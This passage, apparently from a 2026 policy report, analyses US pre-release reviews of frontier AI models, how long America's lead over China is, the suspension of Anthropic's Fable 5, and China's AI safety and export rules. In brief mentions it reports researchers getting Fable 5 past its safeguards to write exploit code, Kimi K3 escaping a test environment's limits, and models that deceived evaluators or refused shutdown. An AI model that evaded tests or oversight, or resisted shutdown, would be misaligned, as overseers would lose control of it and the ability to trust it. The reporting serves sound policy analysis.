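The weakest point of the American design is that outsiders cannot tell whether it is being used for defense or offense. Jervis's closest parallel is Cold War research into hunting submarines. A state that relied on missile submarines had reason to do this research just to learn whether its own were safe, but the same research could help it find the other side's. Testing a model's hacking skill is similar, since defenders need to know how well the model attacks. Unpatched flaws also resemble weapons that depend on surprise, because they are most useful while the defender does not know about them.

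It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. A model can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and a published fix protects Chinese users as well as American ones. Chinese open-weight models can help defenders abroad too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But Chinese banks and power companies are unlikely to be among the trusted partners that get American models early, so they would start preparing later.

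However, a review may matter less than this argument implies. The danger to China comes mainly from the model, and American intelligence agencies could seek access to it even without a review. A Chinese planner who fears Mythos would still fear it if Trump revoked his order. If so, the review adds at most modestly to China's alarm, and abolishing it would earn little goodwill.

If the dilemma applies, the design of the review matters more than its length. A civilian body that published its criteria and reported every flaw to the manufacturer would be easier to recognise as defensive than an intelligence agency working in secret. Shortening the NSA's access would reduce the head start, but Beijing would still be unable to check how the agency used that access.

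### What Chinese officials and state media said

Three days after Trump signed the June 2026 order, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation. She was answering "a query related to AI", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Because that description does not link her remark to the order, the remark is weak evidence of how Beijing saw the review.

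Criticism grew sharper in September, after Amodei called for slower development and tighter controls on China. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the tabloid accused him of wanting to curb China's progress through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to shut the country out of global AI governance. The tabloid added that excluding China from innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

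The next day, a more detailed editorial in China Daily, the state-owned English-language newspaper, described Altman and Musk's support for Amodei as a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. It compared the companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also argued that chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models and that Americans were now turning to software restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

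Also on 14 September, Reuters asked the foreign ministry about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," spokesman Guo Jiakun replied. Zhao, the technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing, not taking a position on any particular way of slowing development.

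China still appears willing to discuss AI safety. The China Daily editorial says that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomes their planned talks. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) reports Chinese experts' view that even the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) concludes that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards.

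A government risks very little by publishing an editorial, and China Daily is written largely for foreign readers, so these statements are better evidence of how Beijing wants others to see the dispute than of what it will do. They also concern Amodei's whole package, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would judge government review alone.

### Chen Yixin's essay

An essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gives the retaliation account more support. Chen, whose ministry oversees Chinese intelligence and the secret police, lists six dangers of AI in the essay, which the CAC's magazine published on 13 September. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it the most senior and most detailed account of AI's security risks that Beijing had yet given.

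- Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten the political system.
- AI makes it easier and cheaper to find software flaws and write malware.
- Foreign intelligence agencies can collect more data, and Chinese users leak sensitive information when they enter it into foreign AI products.
- Countries with an advantage in AI restrict exports in the name of national security, monopolise industry standards and build closed ecosystems.
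- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions create social problems faster than the law can deal with them.
- AI is changing warfare, as its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran has shown.

On cyber attacks, Chen names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade". He writes that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in bulk, and he sees a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. But Chen describes attacks as taking much less effort than before, which in Jervis's scheme makes the dilemma worse.

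Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the essay as a red line drawn before Trump and Xi met later that month. He told the New York Times, according to World Journal, that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries, not a shared humanitarian task. He expects Beijing to put data sovereignty and political security ahead of any international safety agreement.

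Chen's complaint about monopoly is aimed at the United States, although he does not name the country there, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* observes. His six dangers do not include American testing of models. The closest is his charge about industry standards, which could cover a test that only Americans design. He also does not appear to have been answering Amodei. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no mention of the American calls for slower development and no sign that the timing was coordinated.

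Chen's remedies are mostly domestic. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks. This would include a platform for supervising AI security, regular guidance for companies and agencies, better laws, and more research on chips and basic software. Home-grown chips would weaken American export controls, but none of these measures punishes the United States for reviewing models. Chen also calls for deeper international cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with a purely adversarial reading.

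### Why China might build reviews anyway

Brian Tse heads Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. He told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Gabriel Wagner, another researcher, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

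Chinese documents support them. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Biden's order came almost a year before the 2024 framework, so some American influence is possible. But the first American testing agreements came less than two weeks before the framework and are unlikely to have prompted it. Mythos and Trump's order came too late to be the source of the concern.

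Chinese officials also have reasons for oversight that don't depend on the American example. The oldest is control of content, since a popular chatbot can tell millions of people things that the party does not want them to hear. CNA reports that in 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August. Biden had not yet signed his order, and no American company had a testing agreement with the government. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the adoption account, because China let a whole industry wait before there was any American review to respond to or copy.

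Protecting infrastructure is another reason. According to Chen's figures, published in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and together they used over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) each day. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. The more widely AI spreads, the more damage a faulty or hijacked model could do, whichever country built it. Chinese models can misbehave too. Researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British test environment in August.

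The party also worries about its own survival. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) explains that AI can produce persuasive, human-seeming text so cheaply that someone could use it on an industrial scale against the party's rule. Banning foreign models would not remove this danger, because people in China could use Chinese models, especially open-weight ones with their safeguards removed. The party therefore has a reason to review Chinese models whatever Washington does.

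Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes China as regulating AI step by step, without a single comprehensive law. Officials have kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and in 2026 they shifted their focus from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. On this reading, new Chinese rules for AI agents continue a sequence that began before the American reviews. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees the race as a further source of pressure and argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

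A rival can adopt oversight without accepting an American plan. Lian Jye Su, of the research company Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. China relies instead on duties placed on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Its local governments compete for AI companies by offering funding and lower rents. Officials who want both control and growth will probably prefer reviews that delay launches only briefly.

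### How the two accounts answer each other

People who expect retaliation can object that calling some of these motives "domestic" is misleading. Chen attributes the political danger to "hostile forces", and he worries about foreign spies and foreign models. A government that tests models because it fears American hacking is reacting to the United States, even if it tests only at home. Old rules about chatbots also don't explain a new concern with AI that attacks computers, which Chen illustrates with two recent American models.

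American AI capabilities can alarm Beijing even without American reviews. Mythos frightened banks in the United States before Trump signed his order, and it could frighten Chinese officials in the same way. Beijing also does not treat all talk of danger as an American trick. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that Beijing warned of AI's threat to stability even as it dismissed American proposals to slow development. China published guidance on self-improving AI on 14 September, the same day its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering".

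Zhao does not choose between the accounts. He declined to say what percentage of the difference between the two countries' approaches comes from their regulatory systems and what percentage from their positions in the race, because the two factors interact. He also expects wider cooperation to remain difficult because safety is closely tied to competition over chips, computing power and advanced models.

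Jervis's argument is another reason not to treat the two accounts as mutually exclusive. He warns that states underestimate how much they threaten others, and a review with purely domestic motives could still frighten a rival. If China's Ministry of State Security began secretly testing models' hacking skills to protect Chinese power grids, Washington could not verify that purpose, just as Beijing cannot verify the NSA's. China would have adopted a review for its own reasons, but the United States would still have a reason to respond.

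Jervis observes that a state made safe by superior power can use that safety to exploit others. A wider American lead might therefore make American officials more willing to accept safety rules but Chinese officials more suspicious of those rules.

### What each account predicts

Either account can explain almost any Chinese measure after the fact, because an analyst can call a new rule retaliation or can usually find a domestic reason for adopting it. Testing the accounts requires stating in advance what different observations each would predict. The predictions below are inferences from the two arguments.

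| | Retaliation | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after an American review begins or changes, with little earlier drafting | On China's own timetable, or after incidents and new capabilities at home or abroad |
| Targets | American models and companies, and Chinese organisations that use them | Mainly Chinese developers and services |
| Content | Bans, hostile test results, limits on trade or data, secret work on hacking skills | Filings, content checks, safety standards for agents, incident reporting |
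| If the United States drops its review | China eases its measures | China changes little |

A measure's drafting history is better evidence of whether it was retaliation than its timing alone. If Chinese officials were consulting the public on a rule before Washington acted, the rule cannot have begun as retaliation, although they may have made it stricter later.

The target of a measure is usually stronger evidence of its motive. A rule that burdens only Chinese companies is a poor way to punish Americans, and retaliation would be an especially weak explanation if the rule delayed China's own best models. Restrictions on American models are ambiguous, because Beijing may sincerely fear the data leaks that Chen describes. The evidence of retaliation would be much stronger if China restricted an American model within weeks of a new American review, had not drafted the restriction before the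 review, and left equally risky Chinese models alone.

One case already bears on the last row of the table. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and China issued its expanded safety framework that September. This fits the adoption account, which predicts that China will not relax its oversight when the United States removes a rule. It is a weak test, since American companies still had testing agreements with the government and the Chinese framework was only guidance.

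## How much of the American lead a review costs

How much of the American lead a review uses up depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones and how many days the review adds before release. A 30-day delay uses up half of a two-month lead but very little of a two-year one. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. Estimates published in 2026 range from about three to nine months, largely because they measure different things.

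### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This second figure covers a more recent period and doesn't measure the gap between the countries, since companies in either country can publish a model's weights or keep them closed.

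UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability, which is also what the American order tests. UK AISI, the British government's body for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap may have stopped narrowing since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, as of October, though it uses a different set of tests.

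In April, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind in general ability and about four months behind in hacking.

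CAISI gets these figures by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the models' successes and failures, then putting all the models on one scale. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91 per cent of the time. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

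The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In an unpublished CAISI test of translating software tools from one programming language into another, GLM-5.2 passed 42 per cent of the checks, against 61 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 80 per cent for an early version of Mythos. On school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and the early Mythos 99.5, but that test is too easy to reveal much of a gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described as near parity. This difference in scores does not convert into a number of months.

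Public benchmarks may also overstate the performance of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. However, the analysis also warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting services, which can make the models perform worse and the gap look larger.

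The size of the lead also depends on the date of the comparison. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of software that users see. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in another ranking as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 had always been weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in a browser component, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average.

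A Chinese laboratory looks closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched the index score of an American model released only 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 was already out and had scored 60 on that index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. Late in the year the trend seemed to favour the United States. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

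### How long reviews take

American companies do not have to disclose how long a pre-release test lasted, so most of the tests that outsiders can time are of Chinese models that have already been released. CAISI (2026) completed its full assessment of GLM-5.2, which covered general ability, hacking and safeguards, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. UK AISI and CAISI published results on K3 a week after its release, but these were preliminary and covered only hacking. A review of cyber capability could therefore probably fit into 30 days if the testers only have to measure the model, but it could take longer if they find a problem and wait for the developer to fix it.

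A 30-day test may delay a release by less than 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic was still strengthening those safeguards in the month before launch, so at least some of the government's testing took place while the company was doing work it would have done anyway.

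The closest documented case of officials holding back a release is GPT-5.6. Its broad launch was delayed by at most about five weeks, between late June and July, pending the administration's agreement. No public record shows how much of that time officials spent testing and how much they spent deciding.

Filing in China also takes time, and any delay it causes would offset part of the delay from an American review. Chatbots waited months in 2023, but the CAC was still writing its rules then, so that wait is a poor guide to how long a routine filing takes now.

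### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The best-documented interruption of an American frontier model came after its release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including those it employed.

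The directive rested on export-control powers, not on the executive order of 2 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the country. Under American law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

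Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. Anthropic said the model had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built it into their software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Some also had to find out whether their systems had automatically switched to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

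The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, anything the suspension withheld from foreign attackers was already available from a Chinese model.

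On 26 June the government let a limited set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. DW calls them cybersecurity firms, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls them government organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, writing in a letter that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

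To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government broader early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

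The suspension did not give China the lead. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, but CAISI still rated two publicly available American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as better at hacking. However, the directive may have harmed research more than an ordinary review would, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models. A laboratory that relies on such staff could lose development time as well as sales.

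The episode is weak evidence of how much of its lead the United States would lose to planned reviews. Government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its release, and the directive followed a later discovery. The directive also had no fixed end date, so customers could not plan around it as they could around a 30-day review. The episode does show how much harm an unplanned intervention can do, and that one can happen even after government testing.

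### Delays that developers chose

Anthropic had already made the public wait longer than the government did. It announced Mythos in April 2026 but limited access to selected partners so that they could secure important software. The public got a model of that class about two months later, with Fable 5 in June. Officials were also worried about Mythos, but Gold attributes the limited release to Anthropic's decision. A developer that expects to spend two months on a staged release may be able to fit a 30-day review into that time.

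Developers can also release a model with broader restrictions instead of waiting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with a classifier that blocked many harmless biology questions, including legitimate ones from biologists. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

These choices make it harder to calculate how much of the American lead a review uses up. If Anthropic would have spent six weeks on safeguards anyway, a 30-day government test during those weeks adds no delay. If the test starts only when the company is ready to launch, it delays the launch by the full 30 days. Only the added delay matters, and it can't exceed the planned length of the review unless the review runs late or requires further work.

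### Thirty and ninety days against a four-month lead

If the United States leads by four months, or about 120 days, a 30-day review delay uses up a quarter of the lead and a 90-day delay uses up three quarters. Four months is near the bottom of the range of estimates, and a longer lead would make these fractions smaller. The effect on the next model depends on whether the developer keeps working during the review.

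Suppose also that an American developer needs 120 days of work for each new model, and that China produces an equally good one 120 days after the American model would have come out without a review. The table shows how many days ahead the American release still is. A negative number means the Chinese model comes first.

| Model | 30 days, only release waits | 30 days, development stops | 90 days, only release waits | 90 days, development stops |
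|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 90 | 60 | 30 | −60 |
| Third | 90 | 30 | 30 | −150 |
| Fourth | 90 | 0 | 30 | −240 |

If development stops during each review, every review delays all later work. With 30-day reviews, the second model is finished 30 days late and then waits another 30 days, so it comes out 60 days late. After four of these reviews, the American lead is gone. With 90-day reviews, China is ahead by the time the second model comes out.

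If a review delays only a model's release, the developer starts the next model while officials test the finished one. Without reviews, it would release models on days 0, 120, 240 and 360. With a 30-day wait for each model, it releases them on days 30, 150, 270 and 390. The releases are still 120 days apart, so the developer stays 30 days behind its original schedule however many models it releases.

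The American order is much closer to this second case. It does not require developers to stop training during the review. Even a 90-day wait would leave American companies 120 days ahead in finished models, although their lead in released models would shrink to 30 days. Which lead matters depends on the purpose. Customers can use only what is on the market. The government gets access to a covered model before release, so its own access to the best technology need not be delayed by the full wait.

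Official estimates of the lead mostly compare released models, so they already include any delays that reviews caused on either side. Subtracting a full 30 days from them could count part of the American delay twice. A longer wait before release would also shrink the measured lead, even if American developers were working as fast as before.

The same 30 days look smaller on Epoch AI's index, where the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 30 days of progress comes to about 1.15 points (14 × 30/365) and 90 days to about 3.5. At 15 points a year, the figures are about 1.23 and 3.7. Epoch's 90 per cent uncertainty range for one OpenAI model, o1, is 2.8 points wide, so a 30-day loss would be hard to detect from a single model's score.

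Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points. At the usual rate, scores take nearly seven months to rise that much, so 30 days of progress is about 15 per cent of the gap. Measured in time, however, the gap is four months, and 30 days is a quarter of it. One likely reason for the difference is that scores rise in jumps. An open model can match a four-month-old closed model when newer closed models are already well ahead.

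### What the arithmetic leaves out

A review can delay development as well as release if it takes up staff time. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It has since promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Much of this work would be worth doing without a government review, so the review accounts for only part of the effort, but the lost development time accumulates. If reviews took 2 per cent of a company's development capacity all year, the company would lose roughly a week of progress every year.

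A delayed release also delays income that companies need for chips and salaries. If every American company waits equally long, each model still has its usual time on sale before a successor replaces it. The main loss is one initial month of sales from the new model, while older models continue to earn money. A company that waits while its American competitors do not may lose customers for good. Anthropic was in that position in June because the directive applied only to its models.

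The most serious omission for a company planning a launch is the risk that a review overruns. The order's 30-day limit does not cover the whole wait for public release. If the total wait grew from 30 days for one model to 60 and then 90 for the next two, the public lead in the example would fall from 90 days to 60 and then 30, even though development never stopped. A firm time limit therefore matters more to developers than the average length of past reviews suggests.

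Because of distillation, a later American release may also delay some Chinese progress, as ChinaTalk argued. If a 30-day wait in the United States set Chinese developers back by 15 days, the American public lead would shrink by only 15 days. If it set them back by the full 30, the lead would not shrink at all.

How much Chinese developers depend on American models is disputed, and American officials have a stake in the answer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused Chinese developers of such extraction, The Korea Times reports. But Chinese developers also do their own research, and they can keep learning from older American models while they wait for new ones. A delay in Washington is therefore unlikely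 to cause an equal delay in China.

The offset would also shrink if American companies got better at blocking distillation. Chinese developers would lose a source of progress, which should widen the American lead, but a late American release would then slow them less. Each day of delay would therefore shorten the lead by more.

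## What China did after American moves, and why

Between May and November 2026, Chinese agencies took or discussed six measures on advanced AI. Most were guidance, drafts or plans. The clearest new legal duty falls on companies that export certain AI technologies, and it took effect on 16 October. All six came after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and five became public after Trump signed his order in June. Judging by dates alone, nearly all of them could be responses to the US government.

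| 2026 | American moves | Chinese moves |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos; a White House memorandum accuses mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of AI technology | The state planning agency orders Meta to undo its purchase of the Chinese-founded start-up Manus |
| May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign CAISI testing agreements; Trump postpones his order | Three agencies issue rules for AI agents |
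| June | Executive Order 14409; suspension of access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5; more Chinese firms listed as military companies | Tighter rules on overseas deals; talks on limiting foreign access to leading models; sanctions on American companies |
| July | Officials threaten investigations and sanctions over distillation | A call for partners to build a safety benchmark; the commerce ministry denounces "AI hegemony" |
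| August | The administration finishes its testing framework; import bans on Chinese goods are in place | Declared countermeasures against the import bans |
| September | Security agencies issue an advisory on distillation; Amodei calls for slower development; White House accord | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| October and November | Trump rejects "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen | Announcement 48 on technology exports; the planning agency promises new safety standards |

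### The measures and their legal force

In May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Standard (2026) reports that the policy treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from agent misbehavior. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would probably carry more legal weight than the policy.

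In early July, three people told Reuters that Chinese officials had held a month of meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, which concerned limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. One source said officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal proprietary AI technology, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups (The Standard, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The meetings had no legal force. Two sources said the scope was still undecided and any limits might apply only to future models.

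On 13 July a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The tests would cover 31 risks, including false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The invitation did not require any company to take the test.

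AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September, written by a national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it keeps the two earlier editions' approach of classifying risks and then proposing technical and administrative remedies. The main additions concern agents and robots. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, describes a scheme in which each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk operations, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when the agent is retired. The framework also analyses cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

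The Framework is guidance. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, called the first edition "non-binding yet helpful", and the third edition comes from the same committee. The Framework can still matter later, because Chinese national standards may draw on it and industry-specific rules may draw on those standards.

Announcement 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October, is the most detailed of the six. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 at all and would need a licence for the other 26. Of the 23 AI additions, six would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

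The proposed AI prohibitions cover models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and high-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover technology that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if it could be used to attack such systems. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence rather than be banned, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Defenders use that skill as much as attackers do, so the drafters have made some attempt to separate defensive from offensive uses.

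For leading models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture and other core technology. A model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety or some other measure at the time of export.

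ChinaTalk (2026) points out that the last condition is loose, because the ministry names no ranking body and a model could qualify by coming tenth on one narrow measure. The parameter condition is firmer, and only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 meet it, including Kimi K3. It will soon cover more, as Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

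A company can offer the same model abroad in several ways, and the draft treats them differently:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export control |
| On foreign infrastructure | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
| On overseas infrastructure that the Chinese provider owns | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
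| By downloading published weights | The release may get an automatic licence; no control applies to technology already in the public domain |

The draft was not yet final in early December. Comments were due by 15 November, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) described the consultation as finished. But on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes proposals. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies that the automatic licences are also only proposals.

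The announcement's registration rule, however, has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let it come under foreign control. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the rule covers exports already under way. Registration gives the ministry a record of what is leaving the country but does not involve testing the model. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a rule.

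The planning agency was the last to comment, saying in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. One of its officials said that China intended to embed security measures in the development process. A binding rule requiring this would go further than a check at launch, but so far the agency has only announced an intention.

### The dispute over distillation

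Throughout this period, American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. In April, the White House science office alleged in a memorandum that foreign groups, mainly Chinese, were running systematic campaigns to steal American AI work, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet. The dispute escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Officials accused the company of distilling leading American models to build K3, and some said they would investigate Chinese companies and might impose sanctions.

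The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July. It called the American approach "AI hegemony" and warned that China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially undermined its interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. In its own English text, MOFCOM accuses Washington of "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade.

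CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and identifies it as the Chinese government's first direct reply to the accusations over K3. CSET notes that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies and also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. The ministry also said in its defence that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as leading American ones. That is weak evidence, because a developer can distil an older American model for months and still release its own alongside the newest one.

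On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American companies on how to defend themselves against "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Washington has not imposed the sanctions it threatened, and Beijing has responded to the accusations with statements.

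Alibaba, a private company, went further and banned its staff from using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, from 10 July, after a developer found code in it that could detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it. This is the clearest tit-for-tat in the dispute, but Alibaba was reacting to a competitor's software, not to a government review.

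### How Chinese companies changed their models

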